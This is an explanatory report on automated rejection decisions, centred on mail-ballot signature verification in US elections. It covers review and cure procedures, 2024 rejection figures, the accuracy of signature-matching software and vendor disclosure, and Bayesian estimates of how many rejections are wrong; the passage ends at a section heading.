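# Automated Decisions to Reject: Thresholds, Human Review, Cure and Audit, with Mail-Ballot Signatures as the Main Case

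## How mail-ballot signature checks work and what each error costs

In an automated decision to reject, software refuses a person's case or helps an official refuse it. Public bodies use such software on ballots, benefit claims and voter rolls. It usually relies on a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as valid and invalid, often by comparing each case's score with a set threshold. Classifiers wrongly refuse some cases and wrongly approve others. When the case concerns a vote or an income, a wrong refusal takes away something the person had a right to and usually does more harm than a wrong approval.

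Signature checking on US mail ballots is a well-documented example. A federal survey counts the rejected ballots, many states record how many voters later corrected theirs, and courts have ruled on the procedure repeatedly. Signature verification means comparing the signature on a ballot's return envelope with signatures on file to decide whether the voter signed it. Thirty-one states required this comparison in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *How do election workers match signatures?* (2024). Other states use different safeguards. *Table 14*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), lists ten states and Washington, D.C. that check only that the voter has signed, and eight states that require a witness's signature as well as the voter's.

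### From envelope to count

Procedures differ between states and even between counties, but the steps an envelope goes through in Washington State, which votes almost entirely by mail, are a fair guide to the general pattern. The Secretary of State's *Signature Verification & Compliance Tool Training Manual* (2024) sets them out.

The voter marks the ballot, seals it in the return envelope, signs a declaration on the outside, and mails it or leaves it in an official drop box. County workers sort the envelopes and prepare them for review. In San Luis Obispo County, California, a sorter scans each envelope, and trained staff examine the images while the unopened envelopes are stored in trays. The envelope stays shut, so the person judging the signature cannot see the vote.

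The county then compares the signature on the envelope with those on file, which come from driver's licences, registration forms and envelopes it accepted in earlier elections. In Washington, either a trained worker or an approved automated system may carry out this first review. Signature-matching software scores how alike two signatures are and sorts envelopes by that score. In Clark County, Nevada, a machine called Agilis photographs the envelope and compares the signature with the one on the voter's registration application, and people review the signatures it cannot match, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* Such systems are most common in populous counties that can afford the licence and the hardware, according to *The American Dilemma in Election Administration* (Herndon, 2026), a political science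 dissertation on the unequal rejection of mail ballots. If the signature passes, the ballot goes forward for counting.

If a signature does not pass the first check, the envelope goes to a second review. Washington requires a different person to do this review and forbids the use of software. Colorado assigns a team of two election judges, according to Kiowa County Press' *Voting basics*. In Maricopa County, Arizona, first-level staff mark a doubtful signature as an "exception" and pass it to a second level, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *2024 Election* reported.

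Washington's reviewers presume that the signature is the voter's. They compare it with every signature in the voter's record and may refuse it only for "multiple, significant and obvious discrepancies" that have no reasonable explanation. State rules require them to consider explanations such as a hand made shaky by age or illness, initials or a nickname, haste, an electronic pen, and an uneven writing surface. The method borrows from forensic document examiners, who analyse a signature's general features, compare the details and evaluate how much the differences matter. The Washington Secretary of State cautions that the review is not a forensic examination.

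If a signature fails the second review, the county flags it, which is a provisional finding that it does not match. The county also flags envelopes with no signature. Washington calls these ballots "challenged". The county must then give the voter notice of the problem, how to fix it, and the deadline. Washington counties send a form within three business days. California counties must make a second attempt by phone or email if the voter supplied either, and political parties and campaigns can obtain the list of flagged voters and may call them or knock on their doors, according to the Long Beach Post.

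Correcting a flagged ballot so that it counts is called cure. Allard, Grumbach and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State*. The voter signs and returns a form, and county staff may accept the ballot if the new signature matches the one on the envelope. Deadlines vary by state. Washington voters have until the county certifies the result, roughly two weeks after election day.

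The canvassing board, the local body that rules on disputed ballots and certifies the count, makes the final decision and rejects any ballot still uncured at that point. Suspected fraud is handled separately. A ballot may go to the board even when its signature appears to match, if there is clear and objective evidence of fraud beyond the signature itself. If the board concludes that a crime may have occurred, the county must refer the matter to the sheriff or the prosecutor. A mismatch alone is therefore a failure to confirm the voter's identity rather than a finding of fraud.

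### Two errors and their costs

An envelope that carries a signature can end in one of four ways:

| | Ballot accepted | Ballot rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **The voter signed the envelope** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Someone else signed it** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A false rejection means rejecting a valid case, here a ballot that the voter signed, and a false acceptance means accepting an invalid one, here a ballot that someone else signed. The table excludes unsigned envelopes because they are incomplete no matter who sent them, but an eligible voter may well have sent one and can use the same cure process.

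A mistaken flag becomes a false rejection only if the voter doesn't cure it in time. A voter who does cure it has to complete a form and perhaps visit the county office, but the vote counts. In a system like Washington's, software may accept a signature but may not reject one, so it can make a false acceptance by itself, while a false rejection requires a person's agreement. Colorado's rules require a county to stop using the software if an election judge finds that it accepts a signature a judge would have refused. Software still influences false rejections, because every genuine signature it fails to match goes to people who can refuse it.

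A false rejection takes away one eligible person's vote. Herndon counts it among "lost votes", the election scholar Charles Stewart III's term for cases in which a voter did everything required and the vote still did not count. A county cannot add the vote after certification, whereas a benefits agency can pay arrears after a mistake. Thirty-five states and Washington, D.C. require officials by law to notify voters of a signature problem and let them fix it, according to the League of Women Voters' *What is the Notice and Cure Process for Absentee and Mail-In Voting?*. In other states, a voter who does not keep checking with the election office may learn of the rejection only after the election. Rejection rates also differ between groups of voters.

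Rejected ballots can also outnumber the winning margin. In 2024 Adam Gray won California's 13th Congressional District by 187 votes, and Herndon notes that officials rejected more than 6,000 ballots in that race for missing or non-matching signatures. These figures don't show that signature matching changed the result, because some of the rejected ballots had no signature at all and nobody knows how the voters had marked them.

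A false acceptance counts a ballot cast by someone other than the voter. It cancels out one legitimate vote for the other side, a harm spread across the whole electorate. It may also harm the real voter, because officials may refuse that voter's own ballot as a duplicate if the forged one arrives first and passes. A false acceptance is also harder to undo than a flag. A flagged envelope can wait for the voter to respond, but once workers separate a ballot from its envelope to keep the vote secret, they can no longer find and remove it. Proof that officials counted a forged ballot may also weaken trust in the result as a whole. Herndon cites surveys in which between a quarter and a third of Americans believe that voter fraud is frequent.

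Rejecting a valid ballot and accepting a forged one distort the tally about equally, by one vote each. The false rejection does more harm because it also takes a right from an identifiable person who did nothing wrong. Large batches of forgeries would change this comparison, since one person signing hundreds of envelopes could swing a close local race, but Herndon reviews decades of research and finds no evidence of mail-ballot fraud large enough to change an outcome.

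### The case for checking signatures

At a polling place, officials can see the voter and, in many states, check an identity document. They can't see who filled out a mail ballot, so they rely mainly on the signature to link the envelope to a known person. Supporters of signature checks argue that without them, anyone who obtained a blank ballot could vote in another person's name with little risk.

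The National Vote at Home Institute, which advocates mail voting, defends signature checks in *Signature Verification*. It cites surveys in which the checks raised voters' trust in the election and their confidence that their own votes would count. It also argues that signature checks burden voters less than witness or notary requirements. Officials cannot verify a witness's signature, and notaries often charge a fee and ask for photo identification, whereas a voter can sign an envelope at home for free. The institute pairs the check with prompt notice and easy cure, so its argument gives less support to checks whose rejections voters cannot correct.

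Other countries have different rules. Austria and Switzerland ask postal voters for a signature but do not compare it with anything. The United Kingdom compares both the signature and the date of birth with its records. Herndon reports that officials there rejected about 168,000 postal votes in the 2024 general election, or 2.2% of those returned.

It is hard to establish how much fraud the American check prevents. Herndon cites an estimate of one detected case for every 1.7 million ballots cast, a rate that would give about 28 cases among the roughly 48 million mail ballots returned in 2024. The number may be low because forgery would be rare even without the check, or because the check deters it, and it excludes any forgery good enough to pass. Herndon acknowledges the possibility of deterrence by citing Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who compared dropping effective voting-rights protections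 to discarding an umbrella in a storm because one is still dry. Defenders of signature checks can make the same argument. Herndon replies that this umbrella is oversized and keeps hitting passers-by, and that states should keep some protection but make it lighter, above all by giving voters a real opportunity to correct errors. Herndon and the institute are close on this point, but they still disagree about how much harm the check does as states now run it.

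### The scale in 2024

The main national source is the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025), which gathers figures from every state, the District of Columbia and five territories. Voters returned 47,957,093 mail ballots in the 2024 general election, and officials rejected 584,463 of them, or 1.2%. The most common reason was a non-matching or incomplete signature, at 40.7% of rejections, which would be about 238,000 ballots if that share held across all rejected ballots. Late arrival accounted for 17.8% and a missing voter signature for 10%.

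That last number is approximate because the commission's percentages exclude states that did not report the relevant item. The category also includes incomplete signatures as well as mismatches, and it misses some signature problems. Oregon put 96.1% of its rejected ballots under "other" reasons, and states' descriptions of that heading included "All signature issues".

The survey separately counts ballots that states set aside for cure, which totaled 585,457. This happens to be within a thousand of the total number rejected, but it is a different measure. Voters cured 317,191 of the ballots set aside, and officials rejected 270,753. The cure rate, the share of flagged cases that end up accepted, was 54.3%. Twelve states, including Georgia, Oregon and Pennsylvania, could not provide the number of ballots that entered the process, and the total includes defects other than signature problems.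 Washington reported only missing and non-matching signatures, which affected 65,561 ballots, or 1.7% of those returned.

Mail-ballot rejections look rarer as a share of all votes than as a share of mail ballots, because most Americans vote in person. The MIT Election Lab's *Administration of Mail-In Voting* calculates that rejected mail ballots came to only 0.34% of all votes cast in 2024.

The 2024 survey is still the latest national count. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief US* (2026), dated July, relies on it, and the commission's deadline for reporting on the November 2026 midterms is June 30, 2027. The commission found no statistically significant difference in the rejected share between 2020, 2022 and 2024. Allard and colleagues found that Washington rejected 274,278 of about 23.9 million ballots over those years, or 1.1%, for signature problems or lateness.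 Totals can still jump for reasons unrelated to handwriting. In California's November 2025 election, rejections quadrupled from the year before, which Herndon attributes to a new postal policy that delayed postmarks in rural counties. The rate by reason is therefore more useful than the overall rate for judging a signature check, but neither shows how many of the rejected signatures were genuine.

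### What carries over to other decisions

Several features of the ballot case recur wherever an agency uses software to screen people. A single election involves tens of millions of envelopes, more than officials could examine at length, and very few are invalid, as far as anyone can tell. The share of cases that are invalid is called the base rate. When it is this low, even a check that seldom errs on genuine signatures will flag many more honest voters than forgers.

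Reviewers also have little time. Herndon reports that many states do not begin verifying signatures until election day, and quotes North Carolina's elections director as saying that many county staff would work more than 24 hours straight. North Carolina relies on witnesses instead of comparing signatures, but staff who compare signatures elsewhere face similar pressure. Herndon argues that haste makes reviewers rely more on intuition, which is more open to bias.

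Most states also give voters a chance to fix a signature problem before the rejection becomes final. A provisional rejection therefore does far less harm than a final one, and each cured ballot gives officials a record of a flag they later withdrew. An agency that rejects people without contacting them first has neither advantage. Agencies also need to check the base rate of invalid cases in each new setting, because an office where one claim in ten is invalid should flag a far larger share of its cases than a county election office should.

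## What signature-matching software does and how accurate it is

Election offices use signature-matching software to clear obvious matches quickly, which leaves staff more time for the doubtful ones. Its accuracy depends on the model, the signature images and the threshold the office sets. Most of the public evidence comes from laboratory tests, because researchers publish detailed error rates for experimental systems and the companies that sell to counties disclose very little.

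### From image to score

*Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model called SigDiffuser. It is not an election product, but it follows the usual sequence of steps.

The software first isolates the signature in the scanned image. SigDiffuser, for example, converts the scan to greyscale, replaces the background with white, filters out noise and trims the empty margins. It then fits the signature into a frame 336 pixels wide and 96 high, padding with white to preserve its proportions. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step, since a printed line left in the image would look like part of the signature.

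Next the software extracts features, which are measurements of the handwriting. In older programs, engineers chose the features by hand. Some features described the signature's overall shape, and others described small patterns within the strokes. Most current research systems use a neural network, which learns from examples what distinguishes one writer from another. The network turns each signature into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar signatures. SigDiffuser's embedding has 512 numbers.

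SigDiffuser learns this arrangement in two stages. In the first, a program distorts part of a signature, much as crumpling the paper would, until the letters and writing style disappear. The model must then restore the distorted patch using an intact patch from elsewhere in the same signature. It does this by diffusion, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. Since the distorted patch no longer shows the writer's style, the model has to learn habits such as slant and how strokes join from the intact patch. In the second stage, it trains on sets of three signatures, two genuine and one forged, and learns to place the genuine pair close together and the forgery further away.

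To check a new signature, the software measures the distance between the embeddings of the new and reference signatures, and accepts the new one if the distance is below the threshold. Other systems give closer matches higher scores and accept signatures that score above a minimum. Neither the distance nor the score is the probability that the voter signed the envelope. A score of 90 would mean a 90% chance only if someone had calibrated the scale so that about nine in ten signatures with that score are genuine.

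If the file holds several references, the software can also allow for how much a person's signature normally varies. Zhang and colleagues' formula divides the distance by the square root of the average distance between the writer's own references, so a given difference counts for less when the writer is inconsistent. With only one reference, that average can't be calculated, so the formula sets it to 1 and applies the same standard to all signers, however much their signatures vary.

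Some systems train a separate model for each writer, which requires many signatures from that person. Others, including SigDiffuser, train one model on a group of writers and apply it to people whose signatures were not used in training. A general model suits elections better because an election office may have only one or two signatures for a voter and continually registers new voters.

Researchers call signature verification "online" when it uses pen-movement data from a digital device and "offline" when it uses a still image. Ballot checks are offline because voters sign on paper. A scan does not record the pen's speed or pressure, which are harder for a forger to copy than the signature's visible shape.

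### How a threshold trades one error for the other

Two rates describe how often a program errs:

- **False rejection rate:** the number of genuine signatures it refuses, divided by all the genuine signatures in the test.
- **False acceptance rate:** the number of forgeries it accepts, divided by all the forgeries in the test.

Suppose a county tests a program on ten genuine signatures and ten forgeries, and the program scores each from 0 to 100. The genuine signatures score 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 81, 77, 72, 64 and 51. The forgeries score 83, 74, 68, 59, 52, 47, 41, 35, 28 and 20. The program accepts every signature that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

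| Threshold | Genuine signatures refused | False rejection rate | Forgeries accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| 70 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| 80 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 10% |
| 90 | 7 | 70% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 reduces the number of forgeries accepted from three to one, but increases the number of genuine signatures rejected from one to four. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some forgeries in this example score higher than some genuine signatures. Reducing both at once requires a better model, clearer images or more reference signatures.

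At a threshold of 70, both error rates are 20%. This shared value is called the equal error rate, and it is lower for programs that better separate genuine signatures from forgeries. Researchers like it because it lets them compare systems with one number. It is a poor guide to where an election office should set its threshold because it doesn't account for how much harm a lost vote does compared with an accepted forgery.

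In places like Washington, staff review every signature the software does not accept, so the software's false rejection rate is only the share of genuine signatures it sends to them.

### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues tested SigDiffuser on five public collections of signatures in different languages. Each contains genuine signatures and skilled forgeries, which are deliberate imitations of a particular person's signature. The model compared each signature with a single reference and used one threshold for all writers, none of whom appeared in its training data. The researchers repeated the test with different groups of writers and averaged the results. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation, which shows how much the results varied between groups.

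| Collection | Language | Writers per test | References | SigDiffuser's equal error rate | Lowest earlier rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHSig260-B | Bengali | 50 | 1 | 1.85% ± 0.46 | 2.53% |
| BHSig260-H | Hindi | 60 | 1 | 3.13% ± 0.33 | 3.24% |
| CEDAR | English | 5 | 1 | 6.92% ± 5.88 | 1.75% |
| HanSig | Chinese | 25 | 1 | 7.39% ± 1.64 | 9.47% |
| UTSig | Persian | 55 | 1 | 23.48% ± 1.81 | 28.93% |

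The crumpling stage accounts for much of this performance. Without it, the same kind of network had an equal error rate of 6.23% on the Bengali signatures and 12.77% on the English ones. But the best model in the comparison misclassified almost one in four Persian signatures.

The English result is the closest to American ballots but also the least certain. Each test group had only five writers, and the equal error rate ranged from 1.59% in the easiest group to 18.55% in the hardest. A county that received 100,000 genuine envelopes would send about 1,600 of them to staff at the lower rate and about 18,500 at the higher. An earlier model reached 1.75% on this collection, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a result from a single split of the writers can depend heavily on which writers are in the test group.

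The error-free results published for several earlier models on the English collection are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues explain that the scans of genuine signatures had grey backgrounds and the forgeries had white ones, so a model could sort them perfectly by background alone. They removed the backgrounds before testing their own model. A county that tests software on its own files could have the same problem if, for example, its known mismatches came from a different scanner than its genuine signatures.

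Among the mistakes the researchers examined, the genuine signatures that SigDiffuser refused usually looked very different from the reference. Some English ones slanted more and were shorter overall. In one Chinese case, the reference had flowing, joined strokes, while the refused signature was stiff and unjoined. The forgeries it accepted tended to reproduce some local trait of the original, such as the slant in Hindi or the middle portion of the name in Bengali. So the model was most likely to reject genuine signatures from people whose signatures vary a lot, and a single reference does not show how much a person's signature varies.

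### Why these rates do not carry over to ballots

Forgeries are far more common in benchmarks than they can plausibly be among ballots. In the Persian collection, each writer has 27 genuine signatures and 45 forgeries. Zhang and colleagues pair these into 351 comparisons between two genuine signatures and 1,215 between a genuine signature and a forgery, so 78% involve a forgery. This doesn't affect the two error rates, because researchers calculate one from the genuine comparisons alone and the other from the forgery comparisons alone, but it can make overall accuracy almost meaningless. A 2024 model called DetailSemNet rejected 96.3% of the genuine Persian comparisons and still had an accuracy of 77.8%. SigDiffuser's accuracy was slightly lower, at 76.5%, although it separated the two classes much better. Software that rejected 96% of genuine signatures would send nearly every envelope to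 election staff, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little without the two error rates.

The benchmark forgeries are also practised imitations, whereas someone who signs a stolen ballot may never have seen the voter's signature. Allard, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*, describe household swaps, in which people at the same address sign each other's envelopes by mistake. Both kinds of signature should be easier for software to distinguish from the voter's own than practised imitations are. In this respect, the benchmarks may overstate how often the software would accept a ballot that the wrong person signed.

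The benchmarks probably err the other way for genuine signatures, understating how often the software rejects them. Researchers calculate the equal error rate by finding the threshold after they have scored the test signatures, when they already know which are forged. A county has to choose its threshold before the election and, for most envelopes, never learns whether the signature was genuine. If the county's genuine signatures score lower than those in the vendor's tests, the software will reject more of them at the same threshold.

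When Zhang and colleagues trained SigDiffuser on one collection of signatures and tested it on another, its accuracy fell below 80% in five of twelve combinations. In that experiment, its equal error rate on English signatures was 2.5% after training on English, 11.3% after training on Chinese and 17.0% after training on Bengali. The Chinese training set was much larger and more varied than the Bengali one, which may explain the lower error rate. American voters sign in many styles, and a few sign in other scripts. Portia Allen-Kyle of the American Civil Liberties Union of Alabama told the technology news site VentureBeat in 2020 that developers often train signature-matching software on English handwriting alone. The SigDiffuser results suggest that this could make the software less accurate for some voters, though switching between scripts is a larger change than most counties would see.

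The reference signature is another weak point. Benchmarks compare signatures from the same collection, whereas a county may compare a fresh ink signature with one the voter wrote years ago on a different surface. Allard and colleagues report that in Washington the signature on file most often comes from the voter's application for a driver's licence or state identity card. Many licensing offices capture signatures on an electronic pad. Allen-Kyle and Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, argue that people move their hands differently on a pad and that its low resolution loses detail. Their argument has some support from Larimer County, Colorado, where the share of signatures the software approved fell as the county relied more on blurry motor vehicle records, according to VentureBeat, citing Reuters.

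The envelope image matters too. In Adams County, also in Colorado, the approval rate reportedly jumped after the county printed a box around the signature space, which produced more readable scans. Neither county ran a controlled test, but in both the results changed when the images did. A redesigned envelope may therefore be a cheaper improvement than a new model. Zhang and colleagues also note that using several reference signatures usually gives better accuracy than using one, and the Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) recommends that counties collect and keep more signatures for each voter.

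People's signatures also change, and young adults may not have settled on one yet. Cascade PBS's *Pierce County auditor asks young voters to update their signatures* (2025) reports that voters aged 18 to 26 cast 51% of the challenged ballots in Pierce County, Washington, and that many had first given a signature at 16. Illness or disability can alter handwriting, and a new surname may replace most of the letters. O'Sullivan expects software to flag married women, transgender people and survivors of domestic abuse more often for that reason. A program that receives only two images can't take a name change into account the way a human reviewer who knows about it can. Allen-Kyle adds that short names give software fewer turns and crossings to compare. These are likely causes of error, but neither O'Sullivan nor Allen-Kyle has measured how often they occur.

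These differences probably mean that the software fails to match a larger share of genuine signatures in an election than in a benchmark, but how much larger is unknown. There is little field evidence. VentureBeat cites a 2020 study from Stanford University's Law and Policy Lab, which found that automated matching raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74%, in California counties without human review. That is a strong reason to have a person review the software's result before a signature is rejected. However, the increase does not measure the software's error rate, because it does not show how many of the rejected signatures were genuine.

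### Who uses the software and what vendors disclose

In October 2020, VentureBeat reported that Reuters had counted at least 29 counties in eight states using signature-matching software on mail ballots. Most had bought it from Parascript, a Colorado company. The count was a minimum and is now six years old, so it is a weak guide to current use. Clark County, Nevada, which uses the Agilis machine, is a more recent documented case.

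In three Colorado counties in 2020, the software approved between 20% and 50% of signatures, so people had to review at least half.

Pierce County, which includes Tacoma, is reportedly the only Washington county that uses signature-matching software, but it is unclear from public accounts whether it still does. Cascade PBS describes election workers flagging ballots there, but that doesn't resolve the question, because people do the second review with or without software. Julie Anderson, then the county's auditor, told the public radio station KNKX that about 20 to 30% of signatures warranted an extra look. In that year's August primary, the county rejected 1,310 of 279,580 ballots for signature problems, about 0.5%. Nearly all the signatures that needed a second look must have passed, so the share that a first check doesn't clear is a very poor estimate of the share that are invalid.

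Vendors say little that outsiders could test. Parascript's product page, *SignatureXpert.AI*, states that the software compares a ballot signature with one or more references in less than a second. It claims the industry's highest accuracy and more reliable results than even well-trained staff produce. It also says that the software can adapt to changes in a signature over time and that a study in a Colorado county confirmed its accuracy. The page gives neither a false acceptance rate nor a false rejection rate, so a county cannot use it to predict how many of its own voters' signatures the software would fail to match.

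No rule required vendors to publish their software's error rates when VentureBeat examined the question in 2020. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission advised offices to set the software to accept only nearly perfect matches and to have people double-check a sample. It did not say what error rate was acceptable or how large the sample should be. O'Sullivan argued that the public cannot evaluate software it has no access to, and called for independent bodies to test the software.

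The UCLA Voting Rights Project makes a more specific proposal in *Improving Signature Verification and Curing Processes in California*, a memo to a state Senate committee. The project says that the lack of regulation of this technology exposes voters to wrongful rejection. It asks the state to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets measurement standards, test vendors' software for accuracy and bias. It also calls for a review of the software every election cycle. An independent test on real envelopes would fill the largest gap in the evidence if it used counties' actual reference signatures and reported both error rates at their actual thresholds.

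### Approval rules in Washington

Washington's rules are unusually explicit for a state where few counties are known to use the software. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Examination of signature verification system*, the Secretary of State must approve a system before a county buys or uses it, and the approval is specific to that county's election management software. The system must have an adjustable confidence level and a setting at which it accepts no signature that a trained election worker should refuse.

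In Washington, the Secretary of State sets the confidence level for accepting or rejecting signatures, rather than vendors or individual counties. The Washington Administrative Code's *Signature verification system approval report* (2007) requires the Secretary to prescribe the setting in a written report within 14 days of a system's approval. A setting that works well for one county's envelopes and reference files may work badly for another's, unless the state tests each county separately.

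Before a purchase becomes final, a Washington county must test that the system works as it did when the state approved it. The Washington Administrative Code's *Signature verification system acceptance testing* requires the same software version, hardware model and firmware as the approved system. Matching the version is especially important for neural networks, because a retrained network can give the same pair of signatures a different score. The old threshold may then be too strict or too lenient.

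The requirement about trained workers protects only against false acceptances. A program set very strictly could meet it while failing to match a large share of genuine signatures. Washington's *WAC 434-261-052* protects voters against that error by requiring manual review. Colorado's rule on when a county must stop using the software also targets false acceptances. Neither that rule nor Washington's approval standard limits how many genuine signatures the software may send to staff.

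## Estimating how many rejections are wrong

A check's false rejection rate is the share of genuine signatures it rejects, which can be much lower than the share of its rejections that are wrong. A check that rejects only 1% of genuine signatures can be wrong in nine out of ten of its rejections, because nearly all the signatures it examines are genuine.

### The calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for working back from evidence to its cause, connects the two numbers. Using it requires the base rate, the false rejection rate and the detection rate, which is the share of invalid ballots that the check rejects.

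Suppose a state receives 1,000,000 mail ballots, and someone other than the voter signed 1,000 of the envelopes, a base rate of 0.1%. The signature check rejects 90% of the invalid ballots and 1% of the valid ones. The state has no cure process, so every rejection is final.

- Invalid ballots rejected: 90% of 1,000, or 900.
- Valid ballots rejected: 1% of 999,000, or 9,990.
- Share of rejections that are wrong: 9,990 out of 10,890, or about 92%.

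With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false rejection rate, the general formula is:

wrong share = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*]

The next table keeps the check exactly as accurate as before and changes only the base rate.

| Invalid ballots per million | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
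| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |

The number of wrong rejections hardly changes from row to row, while the number of correct ones falls with the number of invalid ballots. At these error rates, most rejections are wrong if fewer than about 1.1% of ballots are invalid.

The share of rejections that are wrong depends much less on the detection rate than on the false rejection rate. In the 1,000-per-million case, 91% of rejections would be wrong if the check caught every invalid ballot, and 95% if it caught only half. If the check refused 0.1% of valid ballots instead of 1%, the share would fall to 53%.

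A cure process changes the result again. Suppose half of the 9,990 wrongly refused voters confirm their signatures in time and no forger does. The state then rejects 4,995 valid ballots and 900 invalid ones. Cure has halved the number of valid ballots rejected, but the wrong share has fallen only from 92% of the original flags to 85% of the final rejections. Anyone estimating the wrong share therefore needs to specify whether it refers to flags or final rejections.

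### How often people misjudge signatures

The best-known figures for human error come from tests that compare laypeople with forensic document examiners. League of Women Voters of Ohio's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), filed in a lawsuit over Ohio's signature checks, cites one such study through its expert witness, the examiner Linton Mohammed. Laypeople rejected more than 26% of the genuine signatures, over 3.5 times the examiners' error rate, which implies a rate of about 7% for the examiners.

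Mohammed attributes the gap partly to working conditions. Examiners use magnification and proper lighting, and they are screened for vision problems such as "form blindness", which election staff may have without knowing it. Even examiners need several reference signatures, while Ohio law required officials to compare the envelope with the single signature on the voter's registration form, which could be decades old. Votebeat (2024) reported that workers in Maricopa County, Arizona, get hours of training but review millions of signatures in a few days. Mohammed told Votebeat that this was "an impossible job" and that workers would get most signatures right but still disenfranchise people.

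The laboratory rates can't apply to final rejections, though. A 26% false rejection rate would mean rejecting about 260,000 of every million valid ballots, and no state rejects close to that many. The Ohio Attorney General's *Defendant Secretary of State Frank LaRose's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion* (2020) reports that Ohio rejected 335 of 1,206,416 mailed ballots for a mismatch in the 2016 general election. Even if all of those rejections were wrong, officials rejected fewer than 3 in 10,000 valid ballots, a rate about 900 times lower than the laypeople's 26%.

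Several things could explain so large a difference. Election staff often start by presuming that a signature is genuine, whereas people in a test know that some signatures are forged. According to the Attorney General, Ohio's two largest counties trained staff to presume that signatures on ballot applications were valid and to err towards accepting them. Many offices also require a second opinion, and voters can cure some mistakes before the final count. The Spokesman-Review reported that, in a lawsuit over Washington's checks, the state's own expert called the comparison between forensic examination and ballot review "apples to oranges" because the staff who screen signatures do not have the final say.

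That objection is a good reason not to use the 26% figure as a rejection rate. It gives less reason to think the remaining rejections are correct, because a second reviewer usually sees the same image and reference signatures as the first.

### Street's estimates

Alexander Street, a political scientist at Carroll College, has made the most widely cited estimates. As an expert for the League in the Ohio case, he calculated that a ballot rejected for a mismatch had a 97% chance of being valid, which means that officials rejected 32 valid ballots for each invalid one. Dwyer and Schlosberg (2020) reported the figure in *Signature verification could complicate massive mail ballot count, experts say*, an ABC News article published a week before the presidential election.

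Very different assumptions produce the same 32-to-1 ratio. If the detection rate is 90%, a false rejection rate of 26% with a base rate of about 0.9% gives this ratio, and so does a false rejection rate of 1% with a base rate of about 0.03%. Under the first pair, officials would reject more than a quarter of all ballots, so the ratio is more believable if it comes from a low base rate than from the laboratory error rate of 26%.

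U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Opinion and Order* (2020) compares Street's 97% estimate with the state's small rejection counts and holds that the estimate misses the broader point, because the plaintiffs had not shown that voters were unable to cure. The judge did not decide whether the estimate was sound. The two sides' numbers are compatible, since Street's is a share of rejections and the state's is a share of all ballots. The next table applies estimates of 97% and 80% to Ohio's counts.

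| Ohio election | Mailed ballots | Rejected for mismatch | Rejection rate | Wrong if 80% are errors | Wrong if 97% are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 general | 1,206,416 | 335 | 0.028% | 268 | 325 |
| 2018 general | 949,104 | 234 | 0.025% | 187 | 227 |
| 2020 primary | 1,565,792 | 217 | 0.014% | 174 | 210 |

Kansas has defended its check the same way Ohio has. *Secretary's Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) stresses that the state rejected only 130 advance mail ballots for a mismatch in the 2022 general election. The low count limits how many voters the check can have harmed, but it doesn't show whether those 130 people signed their own envelopes.

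Street's later journal article, *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024), uses Bayes' theorem to work out how rejection rates should vary under plausible assumptions about checkers' accuracy and how common invalid signatures are. Street draws two predictions from earlier research. Studies of handwriting examination imply that election workers will wrongly reject more valid ballots than they rightly reject invalid ones. Studies of election workers as problem-solvers suggest that these workers will try to limit wrongful rejections.

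Street finds support for both, including signs that election workers learn from past errors and lower their rejection rates. He concludes that their discretion may protect voters from laws that would otherwise disenfranchise many of them. Ohio's figures fit this account, since the mismatch rate halved between the 2016 general election and the 2020 primary while the number of mailed ballots grew. But they are weak evidence on their own, because a primary attracts different voters.

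California's figures are even weaker evidence of learning. Its overall rejection rate for mail ballots fell from nearly 3% in the 2014 primary to 0.9% in November 2024, according to a Sacramento Bee article carried by ArcaMax. Late arrival used to be the most common reason for rejection there, so a large part of the fall may be unrelated to how staff judged handwriting.

Leniency can also let more invalid ballots through. In the example of a million ballots with 1,000 invalid ones, if more lenient staff refused only 0.1% of valid ballots but caught only half of the invalid ones, wrong rejections would fall from 9,990 to 999, and their share of all rejections would fall from 92% to 67%. Accepted invalid ballots would rise from 100 to 500. Street also discusses conditions in which workers' discretion may conflict with democratic norms. One clear risk is that a voter's chance of rejection comes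 to depend on the county. In 2024, Imperial County, California, rejected 2.5% of its mail ballots and Amador County 0.17%, according to a California Voter Foundation analysis that ArcaMax cites. Those rates cover every reason for rejection, so they don't isolate differences in strictness about signatures.

*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* (2026), by Herndon, Kassra Oskooii and Michael Rios, uses a more cautious figure than 97%, citing Street's article for the finding that more than 80% of signature rejections are mistaken. At 97%, officials reject about 32 valid ballots for each invalid one, compared with four at 80%.

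Herndon, Oskooii and Rios also apply the 80% figure to Washington State and estimate that more than 100,000 ballots were wrongly rejected there between 2019 and 2024. That number is an extrapolation, not a count. It is reliable only if an estimate built on general assumptions about accuracy and prevalence holds for a state with its own training, two-stage review and cure process. If only half of the same rejections were mistaken, the total would be nearer 60,000, still a large number of lost votes.

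### What cures prove

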